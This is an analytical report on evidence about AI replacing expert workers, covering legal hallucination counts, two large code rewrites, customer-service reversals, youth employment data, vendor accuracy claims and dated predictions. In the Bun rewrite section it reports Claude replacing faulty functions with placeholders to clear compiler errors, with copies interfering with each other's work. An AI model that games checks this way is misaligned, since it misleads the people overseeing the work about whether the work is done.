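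*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes tests that Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, ran on AI-written briefs. Even the best models sometimes left out strong arguments from earlier filings, conceded points unnecessarily or relied on decisions that a court had set aside. Software can flag decisions that were set aside, but it takes a lawyer who knows the case to notice a missing argument. Such an omission may lose the client the case, but it will rarely appear in Charlotin's database, because a judge has no reason to accuse anyone of a hallucination when every citation is real.

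The climate study dates from November 2026, so there is little sign that progress in other areas has stopped models from yielding to pressure. Repeated tests with the same questions and the same kinds of pressure would be needed to show whether the problem is shrinking. Developers also face a difficult balance, because a model that never changed its answer would resist users who were wrong but would also fail to correct real mistakes that users pointed out.

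Failure to check is a human failure, and a better model could make it more common, because someone who has found 200 correct citations in a row has less reason to look up the next one. Software can do some of the checking. The Free Law Project, a nonprofit, offers a tool that compares all the citations in a brief with a collection of more than 18 million and flags any it cannot find. It would probably have caught the fake cases in *Mata*. But the tool only checks that a source exists, so it would not have caught Deloitte's use of Carney's article, even if it covered academic journals and Deloitte had got the title right.

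### Why a count of errors is not an error rate

Calculating an error rate requires knowing how many times people used a model for the same kind of work. Clio, which sells software to law firms, uses the number of lawsuits as a rough substitute in *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*. When the database held a little over 955 American cases, a commercial service listed about 40 million lawsuits filed in the country since January 2023, or roughly 41,000 for each recorded hallucination. Charlotin also thinks there are not that many such errors, all things considered, although he has built a tool for detecting them and so has some interest in their being common.

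But most of those 40 million lawsuits probably did not involve AI, and lawsuits without AI are no evidence of how often it makes mistakes. If lawyers or litigants had used AI in a tenth of them, the rate would be one in about 4,200. Clio also notes that the count includes only the errors somebody caught.

Nobody knows what share of filings involve AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports the most careful attempt to measure it. The researchers compared complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, with filings from Charlotin's database and with filings from before ChatGPT. Signs of AI drafting appeared in almost none of the complaints from 2022 and in more than a third of those they examined from Santa Clara County, California, in 2026. Such estimates can vary widely with a detector's settings, and one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints.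 Even a perfect detector would show only that a model helped write a complaint, not that it chose the citations.

Recorded cases depend on three things:

recorded cases = uses × error rate × share of errors recorded

Three things have probably changed since 2023: more people use AI, the models have improved, and judges and opposing lawyers know what to look for. The hypothetical figures below show how the number of recorded cases can rise tenfold while the models become more reliable.

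| | Year 1 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Filings prepared with AI | 100,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Share with an invented citation | 2% | 0.5% |
| Filings with an invented citation | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of those that courts record | 5% | 10% |
| Recorded cases | 100 | 1,000 |

Use has risen 20-fold, the error rate has fallen from 2% to 0.5%, and the share of errors recorded has doubled, so recorded cases rise tenfold (20 × ¼ × 2). The lower error rate matters to a lawyer deciding whether to use the model, but courts have to deal with 10,000 faulty filings instead of 2,000.

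By the same formula, the recent decline in recorded cases could reflect either a lower or a higher error rate. Recorded cases fell by 19% between the first and third quarters of 2026. If use doubled and courts recorded the same share of errors, the error rate fell by about 59%. If use stayed the same but judges recorded half as large a share of the errors, perhaps because they no longer thought fake citations worth mentioning, the error rate rose by about 63%. The first account is more plausible because models have improved so much, but the database can't rule out the second.

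A researcher at Stanford CIS checked 117 American entries by hand and found that two involved people without lawyers and one was a duplicate, which is a low error rate for a list of this kind. People cause more confusion by quoting the total as the number of lawyers punished, when most entries involve no lawyer and many record only a warning.

To judge whether a model is worse than an expert, one also needs the expert's error rate, which hardly anyone measures. One exception is *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, in which Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 debt collection cases where a Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment, which is a ruling against someone who did not respond to the lawsuit. They found that 4% of the cases (about eight) had defects so serious that the court should not have ruled for the creditor at all, 10% required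 a smaller judgment and 32% contained errors that needed correcting before the court ruled.

These figures cannot be compared directly with the hallucination count, because the work and the errors differ, but they show that careful auditors can find serious mistakes in ordinary legal work that nobody had flagged. Records of AI errors also leave out the mistakes that AI prevents. In a study by Worledge and colleagues, reviewers given an AI assistant that cited the documents it relied on reduced their errors by up to 62% and their time by up to 34% on the checks that required the most searching.

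## What employers and workers report

Trials can show that a model saves time, but not what employers do with the time saved. An employer whose staff work faster can dismiss some of them, hire fewer newcomers or take on projects that used to cost too much. Two software companies have described such projects in unusual detail.

### Two large software rewrites

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Sumner (2026), describes using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Many of Bun's bugs came from mistakes in managing memory, and Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program can run. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

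Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate Zig's patterns, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide. They tried the process on three of Bun's 1,448 Zig files before starting on the rest. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the translation, two others looked for errors, and a fourth corrected them. Up to 64 copies ran at once.

Bun's existing automated tests were written in a third language, so they worked on the new version without translation. They make almost 1.4 million checks on one Linux system. Sumner adopted the new version only after it passed every test on all six platforms, and confirmed that the tests were not being skipped.

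The process also needed supervision. Copies of Claude interfered with each other's work until Sumner barred them from using the commands that caused this. Later, Claude got rid of some compiler errors by replacing the faulty functions with placeholders. Sumner then told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.

The new version fixed 128 bugs but broke 19 things that had worked, all of which Bun's team has since repaired. In one case, a line that looked almost the same in both languages ran in every build of the Zig program but only in debugging builds of the Rust one. Neither the reviewers nor the tests had caught the difference. The new version is now in wide use. Willison, an independent developer, found it inside an ordinary installation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

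GitHub, which Microsoft owns, rewrote the scaffold that runs its Copilot coding agent. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026), the engineer who led the work, says he thinks a rewrite of this size was not affordable before agents. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that, by Toub's account, the AI cost about $120,000 and the work took three weeks of his own time.

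| | Bun | GitHub Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,496 lines of Zig translated | More than 800,000 lines of Rust written |
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| AI cost | About $165,000 at list prices | About $120,000 |
| People | One supervising engineer | One lead engineer, with colleagues who built and reviewed parts |
| Method | Whole program at once | One component at a time |
| Lead engineer's estimate without AI | Three engineers for a year | A team for one or two years |

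GitHub advertised the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović's *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026) calls this true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's teammates reviewed the work and connected the new runtime to other software. The $120,000 does not include their time. No person read all 800,000 lines, but InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the team divided the work into 128 sets of changes and combined automated tests with human review. The team also kept releasing the product during the migration, so it could find a mistake in one component before replacing the next.

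Rewriting a program suits agents because the old version shows what the new one should do. Engineer's Codex contrasts this with designing a new product, where someone has to decide how it should work and which features it should have. Even in a rewrite, agents can miss behaviour that nobody wrote down or tested.

Both projects are strong evidence that models can do months of expert programming when good tests exist and an experienced engineer supervises, but much weaker evidence that companies need fewer engineers. Sumner says that Bun would never have spent a year on a manual rewrite, so Claude did work that would have taken three engineers but didn't replace any of them. The estimates of time saved also come from engineers whose employers sell the AI they used.

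### Two reversals in customer service

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an assistant built with OpenAI's technology had handled two thirds of its customer service chats in its first month. Klarna said this equaled the work of 700 full-time agents. It reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%, and that customers finished in under two minutes instead of 11. The company expected the assistant to add $40 million to that year's profit.

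In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a person. The original figures may still have been accurate, since an average satisfaction score can hide how badly a chatbot serves the few customers with complicated problems.

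Klarna kept its AI assistant, though people often cite the company as a failed attempt at replacement. In November 2025 it put the assistant's work at the equivalent of 853 human agents, more than before the supposed reversal. Klarna had gone too far in removing people from difficult cases, but the AI continued to answer most of the routine ones.

Commonwealth Bank's reversal was more complete. In July 2025 the Australian bank said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union challenged the cuts before Australia's workplace tribunal, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, accepted that the jobs were not redundant and let the staff keep them.

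Even the bank's own figure looks too small to justify the cuts. Divided among 45 people, 2,000 calls a week is about nine calls each per working day. The bot's effect on calls could by itself justify cutting 45 full-time jobs only if a typical call took most of an hour.

Neither company was replacing experts such as lawyers or doctors. But both misjudged how many people they needed, even though they could count their calls and chats. A law firm would find it harder to notice that its advice had got worse, because a bad contract may cause no trouble for years.

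### What company surveys measure

*Companies Replaced Workers With AI* (Puri, 2026), published in the International Business Times in August 2026, reports in its headline that 75% now say it cost them more. The account is third-hand, since the article attributes the figure to "new industry data reported by ZDNET". Anyone relying on the figure would need to know who ran the survey, how many companies had replaced workers, and whether they measured or guessed the costs.

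The 75% refers only to organisations that replaced employees with AI. If a survey reached 400 companies and 20 of them had replaced anyone, the headline would rest on 15 answers. The result also depends on how long after the replacement the survey took place. Suppose a company saves $600,000 a year in wages, pays $500,000 once for severance and installation, and spends $200,000 a year running the AI. After one year it has spent $700,000 to save $600,000, which supports the headline. After two years it has spent $900,000 to save $1.2 million, which contradicts it.

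Even if the figure is right, it is about costs, not about what the models can do. Puri does not dispute that AI can do useful work, and points to costs beyond salaries, such as the knowledge a company loses when people leave. The headline therefore supports a warning against replacing workers hastily, but not a claim that the models failed at the work in three quarters of cases.

A survey of some 7,000 firms by France's central bank is easier to assess because its methods are public. Genre and Parpais (2026) report that 67% of French firms with at least 20 employees were using generative AI in early 2026. Of those users, 31% said they had already seen productivity gains, which comes to about 21% of all firms of that size. Firms used AI mainly in support functions, so the survey provides little evidence about whether AI can do the expert work that a firm's customers pay for.

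McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 37% of companies saw some effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had stayed flat. Profit is a stricter measure than a manager's impression of productivity, which can be as wrong as the METR programmers' estimates of their own speed. But somebody at each company still had to judge how much of any change in profit came from AI.

If companies were replacing expensive experts on a large scale, more of them would probably have noticed an effect on profit. But companies could see little effect even if the models are capable. They may use the models only to draft emails, or may have passed their savings on to customers through lower prices.

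### Jobs for young workers

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records rather than managers' impressions. The records came from ADP, an American payroll company, and covered 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. The researchers ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could in principle do or speed up, then compared employment in June 2026 with employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

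The study found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in its sample rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three.

The number of young people in exposed jobs has fallen by 11%. The study's best-known figure, 19%, is how far that number is below what it would be if those jobs had grown as fast as the less exposed ones. For every 100 young people in exposed jobs at the start, there are now 89. With the same growth as the less exposed jobs, there would be 110, and 89 is 19% below 110.

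The gap was 15% in July 2025, and it has grown mainly because employers hire fewer young people, not because more of them leave. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) also reports that the gap remains after excluding technology companies or accounting for the effects of higher interest rates. But the gap shrinks after accounting for education, is larger than in national surveys, and partly continues trends that began before ChatGPT. The paper says its results do not establish how much of the gap AI caused.

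A French study, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues' *Generative AI* (October 2026), similarly found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations exposed to AI. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the effect at 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% drop in junior hiring in office jobs. Yet total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

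These findings are compatible because fewer people were leaving their jobs. Suppose a firm of 100 people usually loses and hires 15 a year. If only 11 leave, it needs to hire only 11 to stay the same size. Newcomers then find 27% fewer openings, even though the firm has not replaced anyone with AI. This probably does not explain the whole French pattern, because departures would have to have fallen most in exposed occupations.

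Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests another cause, such as a weak economy. A fall in youth hiring alone is therefore poor evidence about AI. The Canadian finding is consistent with the American result, which compares young people in more and less exposed jobs.

A 2025 study of 285,000 firms by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, as summarised by AI World, treated a firm as having adopted AI if it advertised for people to integrate the technology. Junior hiring at the adopting firms slowed sharply from the first quarter of 2023, while senior employment continued to grow. The timing is a reason for caution about concluding that AI had taken over junior work, because GPT-4 came out only in March 2023 and the models of that time could do far less office work than today's. Some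 firms may have cut hiring because of what they expected AI to do, or for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Why layoffs are weak evidence of capability

A company that says it dismissed people because of AI appears to be reporting directly that AI replaced workers. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from France's Treasury (DG Trésor), finds that the first redundancies attributable to AI were mainly in finance and IT, two of the industries most exposed to it. But it concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment.

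A company can have reasons to blame AI for layoffs whatever the real cause. Investors may prefer to hear that the company has become more efficient, rather than that sales are falling or that it hired too many people. The company may also be laying people off to pay for its spending on AI, in which case the layoffs depend on the price of computing and not on whether a model can do the work. If it later hires contractors or staff in another country for the same tasks, the original announcement will still appear in lists of jobs lost to AI.

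A layoff also happens before anyone knows whether the replacement works. A count of jobs lost to AI in July 2025 would have included the 45 cuts announced by Commonwealth Bank, but the bank had withdrawn the announcement by the end of August. To show that AI had replaced its staff, a company would need to publish, for some time after the layoff, how much work it completed, how many serious errors it made and how many people it paid, including contractors.

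Counting layoffs can also miss substitution. An employer that uses a model instead of hiring a new graduate has no layoff to announce. The American payroll data suggest that most of the adjustment has happened through reduced hiring.

### Fewer juniors or fewer experts?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no relative decline in employment among experienced workers in exposed occupations. Such a decline would be expected if models were replacing experts. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have also found negative effects on hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain.

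The kind of knowledge a job requires may explain part of the difference. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures. Experienced workers gained ground in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which comes from practice.

Solon and McBurney describe King's College London interviews with senior managers and partners at 11 professional firms, which suggest how employers divide work between people and AI. Many of them use a "20-60-20 rule", in which a person frames the problem in the first 20% of a task, AI does the next 60%, and a person judges the result in the last 20%. Partners also use AI for tasks they used to give to junior staff, which is making it harder to enter the profession.

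If the rule described working hours and the AI's share took no human time, a firm could do the same work in 40% of the hours. The interviewees still insisted that human judgement was essential. They know how their firms work, but they also have a commercial reason to say this, because they believe clients would not pay high fees for advice that came mostly from AI. Their account is good evidence of what firms have delegated so far, but weaker evidence of what the models could do.

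A junior's work is also easier to hand over to a model because a senior colleague usually reviews it anyway, whereas replacing the senior colleague would remove that final check. If a model writes the first draft of a contract, the partner can check that draft instead of a trainee's. The model has replaced the trainee on that task, but for the partner this is augmentation.

However, the payroll data can't show that models are unable to do experts' work. Employers may be slow to dismiss experienced staff, and some professions require a licensed person to sign off on the work. The data also end in June 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out.

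Solon and McBurney also report a concern about training, because juniors learn judgement partly by doing the tasks that firms now give to AI. A firm that hires fewer trainees saves money immediately, but if models still need someone to check their work in ten years, it may have too few experienced people to do it.

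## Product claims and dated predictions checked against outcomes

A firm that stops training juniors is betting that in ten years nobody will need to check a model's work. Much of what it hears on the question comes from people who sell models, and some comes from known skeptics. Both groups have made claims specific enough to check against outcomes.

### How to score a claim

Scoring a claim fairly requires the speaker's exact words, taken from the original publication or recording where possible, because headlines often drop a "may" or a "most". It also requires the date of the claim, its deadline, what the speaker stood to gain from being believed, a test of success and the outcome. "By 2021, software will read X-rays better than the average radiologist" can be checked because it has a deadline and a test, but "AI will transform medicine" has neither, so nobody can show that it was wrong.

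A claim was an over-claim if it went beyond the evidence available at the time, whether or not it later came true. The speaker may have made a claim about ability (a model can do a task), reliability (it rarely gets the task wrong) or jobs (employers will need fewer people). One sentence can make all three claims, and some may come true while others don't.

### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

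After the *Mata* case, companies that sell legal research had a strong reason to tell lawyers that their AI was safe. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The start-up Casetext said its assistant, CoCounsel, "does not make up facts". Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw and bought Casetext, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's trusted content. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) collected these statements and found that none of the companies had given clear evidence for them.

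The products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a legal database and gives the model the documents it found along with the question. This makes the model less likely to invent a case. The answer can still be wrong if the search returns the wrong case or the model misreads the documents.

Magesh and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, wrote 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not later keep only the ones that produced errors. Eighty were general research questions, 70 concerned a particular place or a change in the law, 30 were about simple facts, and 22 contained a false assumption. The researchers graded the answers by hand and counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. A separate grader agreed with the original grades on 85% of a sample.

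| Product, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column, calculated from the others, matters most to a lawyer who has received a full answer. On that measure, Ask Practical Law AI was about as unreliable as the Westlaw tool. Its overall rate was lower only because it so often failed to give a complete answer.

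LexisNexis replied that it had promised "not perfection" but that all linked citations would be free of hallucinations. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, the tool named a real case that a different judge had decided. The citation linked to a real document, so LexisNexis arguably kept its promise, but the answer was false. A lawyer could easily read "hallucination-free" as a promise about the answer.

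Thomson Reuters had a fair complaint about the first version of the study, which quoted a company executive, Mike Dahn, as saying that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Dahn was talking about AI-Assisted Research, but the researchers had tested only Ask Practical Law AI (LawNext, 2024). They had asked three times for access to AI-Assisted Research, and Thomson Reuters had refused. The company then let them test it, and it hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

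In a reply that Thomson Reuters published, Dahn said that the company's own tests showed about 90% accuracy and that the study included kinds of questions its customers rarely ask. The mix of questions probably explains some of the difference. But the products also hallucinated often on general research questions, and they were most accurate on questions with false assumptions, which are perhaps the least typical. Even at 90% accuracy, one answer in ten is inaccurate, which is consistent with "nearly zero" hallucinations only if the term covers invented cases and nothing else. LexisNexis also said that its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024).

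Both companies have since released newer products, so the 2024 percentages are weak evidence about what a lawyer would buy today. Later tests have had mixed results. For Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), lawyers and law librarians graded answers to 200 research questions without knowing who had written them. Three specialist products and ChatGPT scored between 74% and 78% overall, compared with 69% for lawyers working without generative AI, but the lawyers had fewer answers that scored zero.

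LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters are missing from those results. Vals AI, which has at least one participant as a customer, lets companies withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. If companies withdraw mainly when they do badly, the published scores will make legal AI look better than it is.

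*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested the two market leaders' tools for comparing laws across all 50 states, using 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%, while answering "yes" to everything would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool reported many laws that did not exist, and Lexis+ AI missed most of the real ones.

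These scores are probably somewhat too low. The answer key came from government lawyers who had overlooked some laws, and correcting it raised a Stanford research tool's score from 83% to 92%. The researchers, some of whom had helped build that tool, did not make the same correction for the commercial products. If the correction had also added nine points to each of those products' scores, they would have reached 67% and 73%, still far below what Westlaw's phrase "comprehensive reports" suggests.

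Errors still reach the courts. beSpacific's *Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in April 2026, in *U.S. v. Farris*, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, the assistant that was said not to make up facts. Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) notes that in October another federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted copying legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

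### An error rate of less than one in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the company advertised that the product drafted clinical notes for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to" and had a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving the company patient data.

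In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces and said an investigation had found the company's figures "likely inaccurate". Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy properly, but paid nothing, denied wrongdoing and maintained that its error rate was correct. The settlement does not establish how often the software made serious mistakes, because "likely inaccurate" is not a measured rate.

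The figure would have been very hard to support. Suppose the true rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 summaries. The chance of finding no severe error in n summaries is then

(1 − 1/100,000)^n

which falls to 5% only when n is about 300,000. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 100,000, the company would therefore have had to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors at all. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person. Software could do some of the checking, but it would have to miss almost nothing. A hospital that sees such a figure should ask how many summaries people checked and what they counted as severe.

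### The robot lawyer

In September 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a complaint against DoNotPay, an online subscription service that called itself "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the complaint, DoNotPay told consumers they could "sue for assault without a lawyer" and said it would replace the $200 billion legal industry with AI. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its service performed as well as a lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check its legal features.

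The company paid $193,000 and had to notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It can no longer advertise that the service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. It settled without admitting or denying the allegations, the ABA Journal reported.

If the FTC is right that DoNotPay had no evidence when it made the claim, the company over-claimed, however well the service worked. The case does not show how often the documents were wrong or whether a 2026 model could write them well. A company could now build a much better service, but it would still need to compare it with lawyers before calling it a substitute.

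### Galactica and Microsoft's diagnostic system

Meta released Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers and textbooks, on 15 November 2022. In the launch announcement, Meta said that the model could summarise academic literature, solve maths problems and write encyclopaedia articles. Meta took the public demonstration down within three days because scientists had found that the model wrote nonsense in a confident tone, including a history of bears in space. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked it about topics he knew and found that its answers were wrong or biased but sounded authoritative.

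Meta had some evidence for Galactica's abilities. In the company's own tests, the model recalled equations better than GPT-3, 68.2% to 49.0%. Galactica's website warned users never to follow a language model's advice without verifying it, but the launch announcement listed the abilities without the warning. An encyclopaedia article is of little use if readers have to check every sentence. Today's leading models can do everything on Meta's list, and far harder mathematics, so the claim about ability was mostly premature. The reliability problem remains, and published papers still contain invented references four years after Galactica.

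Microsoft's claim about diagnosis rests on much better evidence. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested doctors and AI systems on 304 difficult published cases. The doctor or AI system received a short description of a patient, then asked questions and ordered tests, and a language model with the full case file supplied the answers. Microsoft's scaffold had OpenAI's o3 play five roles, including a sceptic who looked for evidence against the leading diagnosis.

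| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of visits and tests per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with Microsoft's scaffold, cheaper version | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| o3 with Microsoft's scaffold, most accurate version | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The paper's summary describes the 80% accuracy as "four times higher" than the doctors' average, which is arithmetically correct. Most of that accuracy came from o3, while the scaffold mainly reduced the cost of tests. The doctors attempted only the 56 newest cases, but the AI systems did at least as well on those as on the full set. Most of these cases appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorised answers are not a good explanation for the AI systems' accuracy.

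The comparison was still unfair to the doctors. All 21 were generalists, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist. The researchers also barred them from using search engines, language models or any other online medical source, because the cases had been published and the doctors could have looked them up. But the researchers could have supplied textbooks or let the doctors consult a colleague.

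None of the patients was healthy, so the test could not measure false alarms. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 people, ten of whom have a rare disease. A system that correctly diagnoses eight of the ten but also gives 5% of the others a rare diagnosis would produce about 50 false alarms. Nori and colleagues acknowledge all these limits and say their results do not yet show that the system works in clinics.

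Later evidence also shows AI ahead of doctors, but by much less than a factor of four. Among the emergency patients in Brodeur's comparison, o1 was right at triage about 1.2 to 1.3 times as often as the two doctors.

### Enforcement in 2026

According to *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026), the FTC now pursues false statements about AI products but avoids limiting the products themselves. In December 2025 it cancelled an order against Rytr, an AI writing service, because the earlier complaint had objected to what users might do with the tool, not to anything Rytr had done. Under a policy statement the FTC proposed on 1 July 2026, wrong outputs would not by themselves break the law, but a company that misstates how likely they are may be deceiving customers.

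The largest 2026 case about replacing human workers was the FTC's case against Air AI. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the company's claims that its sales agent had "infinite memory" and "perfect recall". The FTC alleged that Air AI told businesses the product could replace human customer service staff, but the main charges concerned promises about earnings and refunds. The settlement bans Air AI from selling business opportunities and includes an $18 million judgment, but the operators will pay $50,000 because they could not afford the full amount, CFO Dive reported.

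The FTC also gave final approval to an order against Workado, which sold software for detecting AI-written text. Workado claimed 98% accuracy, but the FTC found 53%, according to Benesch. The software did not replace an expert, but this is the clearest of these cases to check because it has both a claimed accuracy and a measured one. Workado paid no penalty. A small company that expects to run out of money or pay nothing has little financial reason to be careful, though customers can still use the published complaint as a warning.

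### Five predictions

The table covers four predictions and one launch claim that people often repeat. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, made his prediction in a *Financial Times* interview quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*.

| Speaker and interest | Date | Words | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinod Khosla, an investor in health technology | January 2012 | "Eventually, we won't need the average doctor" | None | Cannot be scored, but there are more doctors |
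| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher, then partly at Google | Late 2016 | "People should stop training radiologists now" | Five years, perhaps ten | Wrong about jobs, partly right about ability |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | March 2025 | AI will be "writing 90 percent of the code" | June to September 2025 | Too early for the industry, close at Anthropic |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | August 2025 | GPT-5 is like "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything" | Immediate | Not true of "anything" |
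| Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI | February 2026 | "most of those tasks will be fully automated" | February to August 2027 | Open |

**Khosla.** This prediction can't be proven wrong because it says "eventually." Khosla did add, in the same TechCrunch essay, that the best 10% or 20% of doctors would still be needed for at least two decades, which suggests that he was thinking about the 2030s. So far, the number of licensed doctors in the United States has instead risen, from about 878,000 in 2012 to more than a million in 2020, according to the Federation of State Medical Boards. Khosla looks more far-sighted about computers' ability, since models now beat doctors on many written cases. He returned to the subject in a 2026 *JAMA* article.

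In late 2016, Hinton told a Toronto conference that it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten. Some systems met the shorter deadline on narrow tasks. In a 2020 paper in *Nature*, McKinney and colleagues reported that a Google system outperformed all six radiologists in a test on mammograms. But reading mammograms is a small part of radiology. In September 2025, Radiology's Last Exam tested GPT-5 and human readers on 50 difficult scans from several specialties. GPT-5 diagnosed 30% correctly and qualified radiologists 83%. Two months later, Gemini 3 Pro reached 51%, above the trainees' 45%. Those models are now a year old, so their scores can't show whether deep learning had become better than radiologists at reading images by late 2026, Hinton's ten-year deadline.

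The advice to stop training radiologists was wrong. Researchers at the Neiman Health Policy Institute counted about 37,500 radiologists treating patients in the American Medicare programme in 2023, and expected the number to rise by about a quarter by 2055. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology in 2025. The Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists that year, 55% more than when Hinton gave his advice, according to the *New York Times*. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

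American doctors train for about five years after medical school to become radiologists, so if hospitals had followed the advice and stopped training them in 2016, the supply of new radiologists would have run out around 2021, while demand for scans was still growing. If the advice had been right, hospitals that ignored it could have stopped training radiologists a few years later with much less harm.

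**Amodei** said at the Council on Foreign Relations on 10 March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in 12. That April, Google's chief executive put the share of its new code that involved AI suggestions at well over 30%, so the industry as a whole did not come close to 90% by September. Amodei's own company, Anthropic, came much closer. In October 2025 he said that the prediction had come true for many teams there, and in January 2026 a spokesperson put the company-wide figure at 70% to 90%. Models now write most of the code at the leading laboratories, so Amodei was right about the direction but early by a year or more for most other firms.

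Amodei said that programmers would still have to specify what the software should do. He did not predict that AI would replace 90% of programmers, though people often retell his claim that way. If a programmer spends 12 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, a model that writes 90% of that code saves at most about 11 hours, and reviewing the result uses some of that time.

**Altman** was describing a product on sale that day, so his claim should be judged by what GPT-5 could do in August 2025. Its 39% win rate on GDPval makes the comparison with an expert reasonable for some tasks, but not for "anything". He overstated the claim, which would have been defensible if he had said "many subjects" instead.

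Suleyman predicted "human-level performance on most, if not all professional tasks" (Fortune, 2026), which is a claim about ability. He also said that most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers would be "fully automated" within 12 to 18 months. If he meant that models could do those tasks, good tests in mid-2027 would show whether he was right. If he meant that employers would have handed the tasks over to models, the substitution should be large enough to show up in payrolls and profits.

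With eight months left before the later deadline, the first reading looks possible but unlikely and the second very unlikely. The best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index was under 16% in July 2026. It had risen more than sixfold in nine months and could keep rising quickly, but law firms and their insurers would also have to stop reviewing the work within months. Microsoft sells Copilot to the employers Suleyman was describing, so it gains if they believe him and buy early, even if the deadline is missed.

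### Forecasts that models would take longer

Sceptical and cautious forecasts deserve the same treatment, and models have overtaken several of them.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
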